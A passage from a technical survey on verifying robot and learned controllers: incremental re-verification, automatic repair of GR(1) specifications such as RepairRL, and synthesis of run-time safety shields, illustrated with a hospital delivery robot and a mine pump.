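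A contract has to include everything that the proofs of other components use. The contract above doesn't limit how long a delivery takes, so no checker can use it to prove that the robot reaches the kitchen by noon. If the hospital wants that guarantee, the contract needs a time limit, and a repaired plan that takes a longer route may then exceed that limit.

Tools can sometimes compute contracts that engineers would otherwise write by hand. Bianculli and colleagues describe eVolCheck, which computes a summary of each function in a C program during the first check. The summary covers everything the function can do, and possibly more. After an edit, the tool finds the changed functions and tests whether their old summaries still cover their behaviour. If they do, it accepts the change. If a summary fails, the tool refines it or checks the functions that call the changed one.

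Liveness contracts need extra care because two components can wait for each other. Suppose a door controller guarantees that it will eventually open the door if the robot eventually arrives, and the robot guarantees that it will eventually arrive if the door eventually opens. Both contracts hold if the robot never arrives and the door never opens, so a checker can't combine them to prove that the door opens. For safety constraints, a checker can avoid this problem by showing that each component keeps its guarantee at each step if the others have kept theirs at every earlier step, because then no step can be the first with a violation.

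### Cached results for moving vehicles

*Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python library that checks whether vehicles sharing a road or airspace can collide or enter a forbidden area. The user writes each vehicle's decision rules as a program and supplies a simulator for its movement. A vehicle's starting position may be uncertain, so Verse works with sets of possible states instead of single traces.

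Verse starts with the set of initial states and the vehicles' current modes, such as following a particular lane. It finds which mode changes are possible from that set and computes the states the vehicles can reach in the next short time interval. Repeating this produces a tree of state sets. If none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region, the scenario is safe for the period covered.

The incremental version of Verse uses two caches. One stores whether a set of states allows a certain mode change and where that change leads. Verse can reuse this result only if the set, the mode and the decision rule match exactly. The other cache stores the states that the vehicles can reach from a given starting set in a given mode. Verse can also reuse this result when the new starting set lies inside the stored one, because vehicles that start in the smaller set can't reach any state outside the stored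 result.

Li and colleagues prove that the resulting tree still covers every reachable state if the individual computations do. But a stored set may be larger than necessary for the new scenario, so an incremental run can report a possible collision that a full run would rule out. A user should therefore repeat a failed check from scratch before rejecting a change.

In the experiments, eight cars drove on five parallel lanes, and three of the cars could change lanes to avoid others. Each test first verified the original scenario, then checked one of the following scenarios with and without the caches.

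| Second scenario | Full run | Incremental run |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 451 s | 55 s |
| One car changes lanes when it is 4.5 m behind another, instead of 5 m | 422 s | 230 s |
| One car starts at position 50 in its lane, instead of 39.5 | 366 s | 350 s |

Both changes affect only a few numbers in the scenario's description, but reusing cached results saved almost no time when the starting position changed. The caches supplied about 73% of the requested results in both cases, so a high hit rate doesn't guarantee a large time saving.

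The method also covers only changes to decision rules and starting conditions, not changes to the map, the sensors or the way the vehicles move. It would not cover a blocked hospital corridor if the engineer represented the blockage by changing the map. Verse checks only a limited period of time, so it can't establish that something keeps recurring indefinitely. For vehicles with black-box simulators, it estimates the reachable states statistically, so the result is only as reliable as those estimates.

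### Replaying the proof for a neural network

A robot may use a neural network to choose its speed from sensor readings. The rest of the system may rely on a property of that network, such as "if an obstacle is less than a metre away, the chosen speed is below walking pace". If someone retrains the network slightly, a checker has to show that the property still holds.

Dependency tracing is of little use after a neural network is retrained because retraining usually changes weights throughout the network. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) therefore reuse the structure of the earlier proof. Their tool, IVAN, builds on verifiers that split a problem into cases.

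The networks contain units called ReLUs, which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative input into zero. To prove a property, the verifier computes a lower bound on a quantity that must not be negative. If the bound is negative, the network may still satisfy the property, because the bound is approximate. The verifier picks a ReLU and analyses separately the cases where its input is negative and where it is not. Each case is easier to analyse, so the bounds become more accurate. The verifier keeps splitting unsolved cases until it has proved them all or found a real violation.

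The splits form a tree whose leaves are the solved cases. To check the retrained network, the simplest version of IVAN's method starts from these leaves:

1. Compute a new bound for each leaf, using the retrained network.
2. If no bound is negative, accept the network.
3. Otherwise, look for a real violation in the leaves that failed, and split them further if there is none.

The leaves also cover every possible input to the retrained network, because the input to a ReLU is either negative or nonnegative. The replay therefore doesn't depend on the old network having been safe. The old proof serves only as a guess about which cases are worth distinguishing.

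In a small example, the original proof needed nine bounds, while replaying its leaves on the changed network needed five. IVAN also removes splits that helped little in the original proof, which reduced the number to three.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than verification from scratch for networks that classify images of digits and everyday objects, and 3.8 times faster for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The largest speedup was 43 times. The old and new networks must have the same architecture, since the tree refers to individual ReLUs.

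These savings do little to increase the size of network a verifier can handle. At worst, a verifier must check more than a billion cases for a network with 30 ReLUs, and each additional ReLU doubles that number. A speedup of 2.4 then makes up for only one additional ReLU. In practice, verifiers can handle larger networks because they usually need to check only a small fraction of the possible cases.

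More recent methods reuse work between questions about the same network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that checks whether a network's answer stays the same when certain inputs vary. When the set of varying inputs changes, the verifier starts from the leaves of its previous search. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that records combinations of case assumptions under which no violation is possible, so later searches can skip them. Such a record remains valid if the next question covers a subset of the same inputs. It may not hold after retraining, so a checker would have to prove it again for the new network.

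## Repairs that change the specification

The repairs described so far mostly keep the specification fixed and search for a new plan, strategy or proof that fits it, but sometimes none exists. Suppose the hospital's disinfection point breaks while the robot is in the isolation ward with a delivery for the kitchen. The specification requires the delivery but also forbids a contaminated robot from entering the kitchen, so every plan fails. A repair tool can change the specification until some plan satisfies it, for example by letting a contaminated robot into the kitchen after a ten-minute wait.

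The robot waits, makes its delivery and passes the check, but the check now uses a rule that the logistics manager has never seen. A log entry such as "repaired plan verified" reads the same whether the tool changed the plan or the rule, so the entry has to list the formulas that the checker used.

The checker can also run the old monitors over the repaired plan, which takes little computation when the plan is fixed. If the plan passes them, it doesn't depend on the weaker rule. If it fails one, somebody has to decide whether breaking that rule is acceptable.

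### Which changes weaken the result

The effect of changing a GR(1) specification depends on whether the repair changes the environment assumptions or the system guarantees.

| Change | What a passed check now establishes |
|---|---|
| Weaker assumption | the same guarantees in more situations |
| Stronger or additional assumption | the same guarantees in fewer situations |
| Weaker guarantee | less than before in the same situations |

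A controller that meets its guarantees under weaker assumptions also meets them under the old ones, because the old assumptions cover a subset of the situations that the weaker ones cover. So if a repair weakens an assumption and leaves the guarantees unchanged, the approver still has every guarantee they approved.

An added assumption is easy to overlook because the wording of the guarantees doesn't change. In *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) give the example of a robot that must avoid a door when it is closed. If the robot is heavy, it may not be able to stop in time when the door closes just ahead of it. They add the assumption that the door doesn't close while the robot is within a metre of it. The specification then has a solution, but only under that assumption, so somebody has to make the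 real door behave that way.

DeCastro and colleagues acknowledge that revisions made without the user may miss the mission's original intent, so they propose to explain each suggested revision in a simple statement and let the user respond while the program is still computing.

### Relaxing a task by distance

For a plan that follows a fixed route, a planner can look for the route that violates the specification least, as LTL-D* does when no route satisfies it. This requires a measure of violation. In *Reconfiguration in Motion Planning of Single- and Multi-agent Systems*, Guo and Dimarogonas count how many atomic facts would have to be different for a forbidden step to be allowed.

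They relax the product automaton by adding edges that a region's labels forbid, as long as some other set of labels would permit them. The weight of an edge from ⟨π, q⟩ to ⟨π′, q′⟩ is

W(π, π′) + α · Dist(L(π), χ(q, q′))

Here W is the weight assigned to driving from π to π′, and L(π) is the label set of the region the robot is leaving. The set χ(q, q′) contains every label set on which the automaton can move from q to q′. Dist is the smallest number of facts that must change truth value to turn L(π) into a member of χ(q, q′), and α is the penalty for each change.

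The planner uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the route with the lowest sum of these weights, applying a separate factor to the part that repeats. The relaxation never adds a physical move, so the robot can always drive the resulting route. If the total distance is 0, the route satisfies the original formula. Otherwise, the planner revises the specification by adding the forbidden automaton moves that the route uses.

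Suppose the hospital robot is in the corridor and its monitor is in *contaminated*. The corridor has no labels, but adding *disinfected* would let the monitor return to *clean*, so the distance is 1. Driving straight to the kitchen takes 40 seconds, and a route through a distant disinfection point takes 100. The direct route therefore totals 40 + α, and the compliant one totals 100. The planner chooses disinfection when α = 100, but when α = 20 it chooses the direct route, with a total of 60, and breaks a rule it could have kept.

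After the relaxed step, the monitor is in the *clean* state even though the robot is still contaminated. Later kitchen visits add nothing to the distance, so ten contaminated visits count the same as one. The measure also doesn't reflect how much harm a violation does, because switching any fact adds the same amount to the distance.

Guo and Dimarogonas tested the method on a simulated team of four robots. Robot 1 had to collect goods at three places and meet robot 4 at one of them, but robot 4's instructions specified a different unloading point. The planner produced several plans.

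| Plan | Distance from robot 1's task | Distance from robot 4's task | Combined travel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 4 unloads and also goes to the meeting | 0 | 0 | 188 |
| Robot 4 goes to the meeting but violates its own task | 0 | 8 | 161 |
| The robots don't meet | 2 | 0 | 146 |

If both tasks have equal priority, the plan without a meeting costs 146 + 2α, which is less than 188 when α is below 21. The paper gives α = 30 for this plan, but at that value it would cost 206. At α = 20, one of the values the researchers say they tried, it costs 186, just below 188. A small change in α therefore determines whether the robots skip a meeting they could have held.

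### The mine pump

A reactive controller needs a different kind of repair, because the failure is usually in an assumption about the environment. RepairRL, the system that Georgescu and colleagues present in their 2025 paper, repairs such specifications while a machine is running. In their mine, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses when to pump, based on electricity prices, switching costs and a penalty for high water. A shield overrides choices that would break the specification. Written as formulas, the pump rules from the introduction to GR(1) and the assumptions behind them are:

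- Guarantee: G(highwater → X pump)
- Guarantee: G(methane → X ¬pump)
- Assumption: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)
- Assumption: after two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.

Suppose the sensors report high water and methane at the same step. This violates the assumption that the two never coincide, so RepairRL pauses the agent and proceeds as follows:

1. *Weaken the assumptions.* A program that learns logical rules from examples looks for weaker assumptions that allow the observed trace. In this case, it removes the violated assumption.
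2. *Test realisability.* A synthesis tool checks whether any controller can still meet both guarantees. If one can, RepairRL builds a new shield and leaves the guarantees alone. Here none can, because the two guarantees now conflict.
3. *Find a counter-strategy.* The tool computes how the environment can force a violation, which it can do here by producing high water and methane together.
4. *Weaken the guarantees.* The learning program looks for weaker guarantees under which the forced behaviour no longer counts as a violation. If the result is still unrealisable, the tool finds another counter-strategy, and the program tries again.
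5. *Build a new shield* from the repaired specification and let the agent continue.

The repair weakens the high-water rule to G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump) and leaves the methane rule unchanged. The old and new versions require the same behaviour unless high water and methane coincide, in which case the new version keeps the pump off and the water may keep rising.

The formulas give no reason to prefer this choice over the reverse, running the pump despite the methane. Georgescu and colleagues justify it by assuming that pumping after methane appears is highly dangerous. That is a judgement about mines, and a different judgement might be right for a mine with trapped workers and a spark-proof pump.

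### What the repaired controllers achieved

The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided. The researchers then tested them in a mine where the two could coincide. In the table, DQN is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Average reward in the changed mine | Runs that satisfied the repaired rules |
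|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with a shield for the original rules | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with RepairRL | −765 | 100% |

RepairRL matched the fixed controller's 100% compliance and earned a much better reward, but compliance was measured against the repaired rules. Any controller breaks one of the original rules when high water and methane coincide, so scoring against the original rules would have shown failures for RepairRL too.

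The best argument for changing the rules comes from how the unrepaired shield behaved. When no pump setting satisfied both guarantees, the shield passed the agent's own choice through. Because the rewards penalised high water, the agent then always kept the high-water rule, and at some point in every test run it broke the methane rule by pumping while methane was present.

The repaired rules don't require that the water ever goes down. Adding that requirement made the specification unrealisable, because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. Realisability was restored by assuming that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often, so the guarantee that the water will go down depends on this assumption. Because it is a liveness assumption, a monitor can only warn that methane hasn't been absent for two consecutive steps in a long time.

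The other test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, the submarine started using two units per step once its supply had fallen to 48 of its 64 units.

RepairRL satisfied the oxygen rule and never ran out of oxygen. A shield built for the original consumption rate failed in every run. RepairRL's average reward was 59, against 76 for a shield that had the repaired specification from the start. Two methods that learn to avoid risk during training instead of using a shield also satisfied the oxygen rule, but they earned only about 20.

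The repair log records that RepairRL removed two of the four requirements to keep rescuing divers. Each requirement covered one depth at which divers appear, and the two removed were for the deepest levels. The 100% success rate doesn't reflect this because it measures only the oxygen rule. An operator who had approved the submarine as a rescue vehicle would probably want to know that it is no longer required to rescue divers at those depths.

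### What the soundness theorem covers

Georgescu and colleagues state a soundness theorem for their repair procedure, with a proof sketch that relies on earlier work. According to the theorem, the repaired specification has these properties:

- The observed trace satisfies the new assumptions.
- Some controller meets the new guarantees whenever the environment meets the new assumptions.
- Every trace that satisfied the old assumptions satisfies the new ones.
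- Every trace that satisfied the old guarantees satisfies the new ones.

A specification in which every assumption and guarantee is "true" has all four properties. The theorem therefore guarantees that a controller can implement the repaired specification, but not that the repair keeps any of the original rules. The algorithm tries smaller changes before larger ones, so it is unlikely to remove every rule, but the theorem does not limit the size of the change or specify which rules must remain.

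The researchers also conclude that the agent can safely continue from its current state. This doesn't follow from the four properties, because a controller that succeeds from the initial state may do so by avoiding the state the agent is now in. At its maximum depth of 92, the submarine needs 23 steps to surface, which use 23 units of oxygen at the normal rate or 46 at the double rate. The original shield would let it reach the bottom with 30 units left, but if the rate doubled then, no controller could save it. In the experiment, the rate doubled when 48 units were left, which is just enough to surface from any depth. A repair tool should therefore test whether the new specification is realisable from the current state as well as from the initial one.

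### Searching for a milder change

RepairRL's procedure adapts one that Buckworth and colleagues published in 2023. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) shows that this earlier procedure can give up a safety rule unnecessarily, because it stops at the first workable repair it finds. The paper's example is a controller that gives two devices access to a shared data connection. The controller must eventually grant every request, but never while the connection is locked, and the specification assumes that the connection is never locked.

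After observing a lock, the earlier procedure dropped both the assumption that the connection is always unlocked and the rule against granting access during a lock. A milder repair assumes only that every lock eventually ends. The controller can then wait out each lock and keep all its guarantees.

The 2026 method compares many such repairs. It weakens an "if … then" formula by adding a condition to the "if" part, as in the mine pump, or an alternative to the "then" part. It can also allow a requirement to be met eventually instead of at a particular step. This change can turn a safety constraint into a liveness requirement. If a tool applied it to the methane rule, the pump would only have to stop at some time after methane appears, and no monitor could report a violation.

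Between two repairs with the same assumptions, the method chooses the one with stronger guarantees. If the guarantees are the same, it chooses the one with stronger assumptions. This is the opposite of the usual advice to choose weak assumptions so that the controller works in more situations. The method keeps assumptions strong because a single observation fits many different weakenings. A large weakening may allow a lot of behaviour that never occurs and still exclude what happens next. The method then has to weaken the assumptions again and may lose a guarantee as a result.

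If two repairs keep different guarantees, the method ranks neither above the other. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the words in the pump rules with letters: a requires c at the next step, and b forbids it. Nobody can tell from the letters which rule matters more. The choice is clear to a reader who knows that b stands for methane and c for the pump, but the program doesn't have that information, so both repairs should go to somebody who knows what the letters mean.

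On five standard examples, the researchers compared their method with a simple one that deletes formulas. For the mine pump, deletion leaves a choice between a pump that is always on and one that is always off. The new method found a preferable repair in all five examples, and the paper reports that each repair kept all the original guarantees.

The mine pump's two rules can both be kept only if the new assumptions still exclude high water with methane in every situation that the controller cannot avoid. These assumptions may fit the one observed trace but may not hold in the mine. The researchers count it as an advantage that, with a single solution, a stakeholder doesn't have to choose between the two rules. However, someone who knows the mine would still have to judge whether the new assumptions are true.

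The search is also slow. For the mine pump, it went through 3,762 realisable and 809 unrealisable specifications before reaching a result. The researchers therefore recommend computing repairs in advance for failures that an engineer can foresee. The approver can then also review the weaker rules before the robot sets off.

### Whether a tool should weaken rules by itself

The main argument for automatic weakening is that the old guarantee is no longer available. When the synthesis tool reports that a specification is unrealisable, no controller can meet it under the weakened assumptions. The machine will still do something, and even stopping has consequences. A stopped submarine still uses oxygen, and a hospital robot that stops in a corridor may block a bed on its way to surgery. If the decision must be made within seconds, there may be no time to reach the person responsible for the rule.

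Weakening the specification explicitly also leaves a record. RepairRL logs the violated assumption and every formula that the repair changed or removed. An operator learns more from this log than from a controller that satisfies as much of the specification as it can without reporting what it violates.

The main argument against changing the specification is that the tool may drop a safety rule without the consent of the person who relies on it. The hospital's infection-control team wrote the kitchen rule for reasons the formula doesn't contain. The team might have preferred to cancel the delivery, send a porter, or move the food out of the kitchen first, but none of these options is in the robot's model.

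Unrealisability means only that no controller can meet the guarantees against *every* behaviour the assumptions allow. In a particular run, the environment may be less hostile, and the submarine could probably still reach some of the deep divers. But once the repair has deleted that duty, the specification no longer requires it to try. Adding a condition to a rule, as in the mine pump, does less damage than deleting the rule because the rule still applies wherever the condition holds.

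The observation that triggers a repair may also be wrong. A faulty sensor that reports methane during high water leads to the same repair as real methane. The procedure has no step for restoring a rule when a technician replaces the sensor, and each new repair can only weaken the specification further. After several incidents, the current rules may differ greatly from the approved ones even if each change was small.

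### Formulas that no repair may weaken

One compromise is to mark some formulas as protected before the machine starts. The tool may then weaken the others, but must report failure if it can't find a solution that keeps the protected ones. In the mine, the engineer would protect the methane rule. The repair would be the same as RepairRL's, but it would follow from a decision the engineer made in advance.

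The priority weights of Guo and Dimarogonas come close to this. Each robot's task has its own weight, and the same method can weight parts of a single robot's task differently. But a high weight only penalizes a violation and doesn't rule it out. If the robot has no compliant route to the kitchen, a planner that must return a route will violate the rule at any finite weight. To prevent violations of the kitchen rule, the planner has to exclude every edge whose distance for that rule is above 0.

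For GR(1) specifications, the tool must exclude the protected guarantees from the formulas it may weaken. It also must not add assumptions on its own. Otherwise it could leave the methane rule unchanged but assume that methane never appears, so the rule would have no effect.

The protected formulas may conflict with one another. If the engineer protects both pump rules, the tool cannot offer a repair for when high water and methane occur together. The engineer can find such conflicts in advance by removing all the assumptions that might fail and testing whether the protected guarantees are still realisable together. The methane rule alone passes this test, because a controller can always keep the pump off. The two rules together fail, so the engineer must choose between them or provide a fallback, such as evacuating the mine.

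Choosing a few protected rules is also easier than ranking all of them. Georgescu and colleagues leave priorities to future work and warn that stakeholders in large industrial specifications may not know enough about the details to set sensible weights. The infection-control team only has to say that no repair may change the kitchen rule, without comparing that rule with every rule about charging or corridor traffic. It also has to accept that the robot will sometimes wait outside with the delivery until somebody decides what to do.

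## Shields that correct actions at run time

All the checks described so far run after a repair and before the robot acts on it. A shield works later, at the moment of each action. It sits between the planner and the motors and replaces any action that could make a violation unavoidable. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for digital circuits that are too complex to verify. Engineers now also use them with learned controllers.

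The guarantee that a shield provides rests on a short argument:

1. In the model, the shield keeps the constraint no matter which actions the planner proposes.
2. The robot carries out only actions that have passed through the shield.
3. The world behaves in a way that the model allows.
4. So the robot never violates the constraint.

This argument does not depend on the plan, so an engineer can verify the shield once and the result holds for the original plan, every repaired version, and any actions that a technician or a language model suggests. Re-verification, by contrast, has to be repeated for each new repair. Bloem and colleagues suggest that shields could simplify certification, because an authority would only have to certify the shield, or the program that synthesises it, instead of the complex system behind it.

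A shield's safety guarantee applies to the robot's actions, not to its plan. If a repaired plan sends a contaminated robot into the kitchen, the shield replaces that step, and the robot carries out a sequence of actions that nobody planned or approved. The shield enforces only the constraints that the engineer built into it. Its guarantee also no longer holds if something happens that the model rules out, which is often why the plan needed repair.

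### The game behind a shield

Suppose the way from the isolation ward to the disinfection point leads through a one-way service passage, which also has a door into the kitchen. The passage is a fire escape, so a second safety rule forbids the robot from stopping there. Staff sometimes leave a bed in front of the disinfection door, blocking the robot.

After a trolley blocks the corridor, the planner proposes a route from the pharmacy through the ward, the passage and the disinfection point to the kitchen. If the model treats the disinfection door as clear, this route satisfies both rules and passes a re-check. But if a bed blocks the door while the robot is in the passage, the robot must either enter the kitchen contaminated or stop in the fire escape.

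A filter that tested only whether the next action breaks a rule would let the robot into the passage. The shield has to act one step earlier, in the ward. To find such points, a synthesis program treats the situation as a game between the robot and its environment:

1. Build a graph whose nodes pair each state of the world model with the states of the monitors.
2. At each step, let the environment choose first, here whether the disinfection door is clear or blocked. The robot then chooses its move.
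3. Start with the set W₀ of all nodes at which no monitor is in *violated*.
4. Remove every node at which some choice by the environment leaves the robot no move into the set. In symbols, Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ ∩ Pre(Wₙ), where Pre is the operation that Livingston's synthesis uses.
5. Repeat until nothing changes. The remaining set W is the winning region.
6. At each node, allow exactly those moves that lead into W.

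This method starts with every state that isn't yet a violation and removes states from that set, whereas Livingston's starts from the goal and adds them. The table shows the two nodes that matter in the hospital.

| Node | Moves if the door is clear | Moves if the door is blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ward, contaminated | wait, pharmacy, passage | wait, pharmacy, passage | stays in W, because the robot can wait or go back |
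| passage, contaminated | disinfection point, kitchen, stop | kitchen, stop | removed, because both moves at a blocked door break a rule |

The next round removes nothing more, so the shield forbids the move from the ward to the passage and allows the other two. If the robot could neither wait in the ward nor go back, the next round would remove the ward too, and the shield would keep the robot out of it.

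A robot that starts in W can stay there forever, because every node in W has an allowed move for each choice the environment can make. The shield therefore always has a safe action to choose in the model. Solving the game takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges in the graph.

In some systems, the shield has to act several steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to two litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore refuses to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although an overflow is still seconds away.

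### Interfering as little as possible

A shield that parked the robot for good would also keep it out of the kitchen. To exclude such solutions, Bloem and colleagues require that a shield change the system's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Their definition uses two measures:

- d(o, o′) measures how far the corrected output o′ departs from the original output o. It is 0 if the two are the same, rises at every step where they differ, and never falls.
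- v(o) measures how badly the original output violates the specification. It is 0 if there is no violation.

A shield is optimal if, in every run, the corrected output o′ satisfies the specification and d(o, o′) ≤ v(o). This implies that an optimal shield cannot change anything before a violation is unavoidable. If it did, the system could still continue in a way that satisfies the specification, so v(o) would be 0. But d(o, o′) would already be above 0 and could never decrease, which contradicts d(o, o′) ≤ v(o).

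When the robot leaves the ward, a violation is not yet "unavoidable" in the sense of this proof, because the disinfection door may stay clear. Under a literal reading of the result, the shield therefore may not intervene in the ward, and once the robot is in the passage, it is too late to intervene. No shield can then meet both conditions of the definition. The shields that Bloem and colleagues build instead intervene as soon as the environment could force a violation, which is the rule that the game computes.

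Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, define a shield as minimally intervening if it replaces an action only when that action could take the system out of the region where the shield can guarantee safety. They show that such a shield lets through every action that the most permissive safe controller allows.

Every safety constraint that a controller can enforce has exactly one most permissive controller, but liveness requirements generally don't. For example, a robot that must eventually reach the dock can always wait one more step, but a shield that allowed this every time would let it wait forever.

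The definitions also have to limit how long a correction may last. Bloem and colleagues call a shield k-stabilising if it deviates for at most k steps in a row after an error. If the system makes another error during this recovery, the shield may enter a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the constraints but no longer has to keep its changes small.

In one test, a shield corrected a traffic-light controller with a deliberate bug that sometimes switched the green light directly from a farm road to the highway. When it did, the shield showed red in both directions for one step and then passed the controller's output through again.

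For some specifications, no finite k is enough. Suppose a robot may use either of two lifts but must then keep to the same one, and the controller's first command selects both at once. The shield picks one lift, but the controller may keep selecting the other forever, in which case the shield has to override it at every step.

Other definitions of a small correction may suit systems whose errors come in bursts. In *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, Pandya and Wakankar (2020) choose corrections that minimise the expected number of changes over the next H steps. They compare shields by the long-run probability of a deviation and by the longest possible series of deviations. They calculate this probability for completely random inputs, so it is only a rough guide to how often a shield would override a real planner.

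### Correcting an action or offering a menu

The shields described so far correct an action after the planner has proposed it. Alshiekh and colleagues compare them with shields that give the planner a list of safe actions before it chooses. Both kinds use the same winning region. In the ward, a correcting shield would replace "enter the passage" with "wait", while the other kind would list "wait" and "return to the pharmacy".

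A correcting shield works with any planner, including a finished product from an outside company, because the planner doesn't have to choose from a list of safe actions. But the shield has to choose the replacement action without information about the robot's task. Corsi and colleagues use the safe action numerically closest to the proposed one, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good long-term results.

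A planner can reduce this problem by ranking several actions by preference and letting the shield take the first safe one. In a simulated 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that a learning program reached the best route only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. Versions that submitted a single action settled on a worse route.

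Shields that offer the agent a menu of safe actions may also help during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one only after training. An agent trained with a correcting shield may never stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. In that case, the shield must stay in place after training.

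A shield that lists the allowed moves in advance also helps with plan repair. The planner can restrict its search to those moves, so the shield will not override the repaired plan as long as the model is right. If no permitted route reaches the kitchen, the planner detects this before the robot sets off.

### What enforcement can achieve in principle

Research on enforcing rules at run time began with software. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) traces its foundations partly to Fred Schneider, whose monitors block a program's execution as soon as they recognise a violation. Such a monitor is like a shield that can correct a program only by stopping it. It can enforce only safety constraints, because no finite history violates a liveness requirement.

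Stopping is enough to satisfy the hospital's kitchen rule alone, since a contaminated robot may wait outside the kitchen forever. But stopping in the passage violates the fire-escape rule, so stopping is not enough when both rules apply.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied edit automata, which can also suppress actions or insert new ones, and can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a rule might require every payment to eventually have an entry in a log. An edit automaton can hold back each payment until the program writes the entry, then release both. If the program never writes the entry, the payment never happens and the rule still holds. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot delay the payment this way, and it has no violation to act on when the payment happens because the entry could still come later.

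This works only if actions can be delayed. Bloem and colleagues point out that a shield for a reactive system must respond within the same time step, without information about future inputs, and cannot halt the system or add or remove time steps. For example, a robot can't delay a ward visit until after the disinfection that has to follow it.

Shields can still enforce a requirement that something must happen if the requirement has a deadline, because the deadline makes it a safety constraint. The monitor then has to count the remaining steps, which makes the game larger. When Bloem and colleagues raised the deadline from 12 steps to 16 for one common rule about the order of events, synthesis time rose from 5.4 seconds to 377.

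### What shields cost

The time needed to synthesise a shield varies widely. The bus arbiter in the table is a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared data connection.

| Constraints | Source | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter, 12 automaton states, 3 outputs | Bloem and colleagues | 0.1 s |
| Bus arbiter, 18 automaton states, 4 outputs | Bloem and colleagues | 242 s |
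| Bus arbiter, 12 automaton states, 7 outputs | Bloem and colleagues | more than an hour, unfinished |
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Alshiekh and colleagues | 2 s |
| Water tank | Alshiekh and colleagues | less than 1 s |
| Robot avoiding obstacles, coarse grid | Corsi and colleagues | 3 min 12 s |
| Robot avoiding obstacles, fine grid | Corsi and colleagues | 19 min |

In the worst case, the time needed to build a k-stabilising shield grows exponentially with the number of automaton states in the rules it enforces. Time can also differ greatly between rule sets with the same number of states. Two sets of bus rules both have 12, but building the shield took a tenth of a second for one and didn't finish in an hour for the other. Bloem and colleagues argue that a system usually has few critical rules, and that these often need only a single state. The hospital's kitchen rule is about as simple,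 but the model also has to include facts such as the fluid at the disinfection point, and each fact multiplies the number of nodes.

Once built, a shield usually needs little time per step. After optimisation, the shield for one bus rule had only 77 logic gates and 4 memory elements. If the constraints change during execution, for instance because a robot discovers new obstacles, a traditional shield has to be rebuilt from scratch, which takes more computation.

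Corsi and colleagues avoid most of this work by preparing a separate safe controller for each place where an obstacle might be. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program combines the relevant controllers:

1. At each state, keep only the actions that all of them allow.
2. Remove states with no actions left, along with any actions that might lead to them.
3. Repeat until every remaining state has an allowed action.

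The removal is necessary because each controller may have a way out that another forbids. For example, one may require the robot to turn left while another requires it to turn right. In the coarsest version, the robot's field of view had 400 cells, which allowed 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of obstacles. Preparing a shield for each arrangement would be impossible, but preparing 400 controllers took about three minutes.

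In 70 random navigation tasks for each of three grid sizes, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than building a new one. But the simulated vehicle chose a new action every 0.1 seconds, so an adaptation that takes seconds can't keep up. A real robot would have to slow down or rely on an older shield until the adaptation finished.

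In Corsi and colleagues' method, each shield treats everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so it permits only actions after which the robot can stay safe within the area it has already seen. Because of this restriction, the old shield can stay in use when a new one has no safe action for the robot's current state. They prove that the robot always has a safe action if no obstacle moves, so the guarantee does not cover a corridor where somebody is pushing a trolley.

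In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, learning programs with a shield did at least as well as those without, and most learned faster. A simulated car never crashed with a shield but was still crashing without one at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of the oxygen rule without changing the score.

These tests favour shields somewhat. In the grid and driving tasks, the scoring penalised the violations that the shield prevented, and the grid shields used exact models of the environment. If a task rewards risky behaviour or the model overestimates risk, a shield will probably reduce the agent's reward more.

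### Clocks and continuous quantities

Some of these results change when time is continuous. In a step-by-step game, waiting is one move among others, but in continuous time a system can violate a rule by doing nothing for too long. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a light that must go off within five time units of being switched on. If the light is still on at the last moment, the shield has to switch it off, because there is no way to tell whether the system was about to do so. The shield may therefore intervene even though the system has made no mistake.

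A logically correct correction can be impossible when it involves measured quantities. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) discusses an engine whose fuel-mixture error must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. A shield that treats these limits as two independent facts may correct only the second, and so require an error that is both above 0.2 and below 0.02. The paper's method finds and excludes such contradictions during synthesis. It can also select smooth corrections, because a value that jumps around may be useless to an engine even if it stays within the permitted range.

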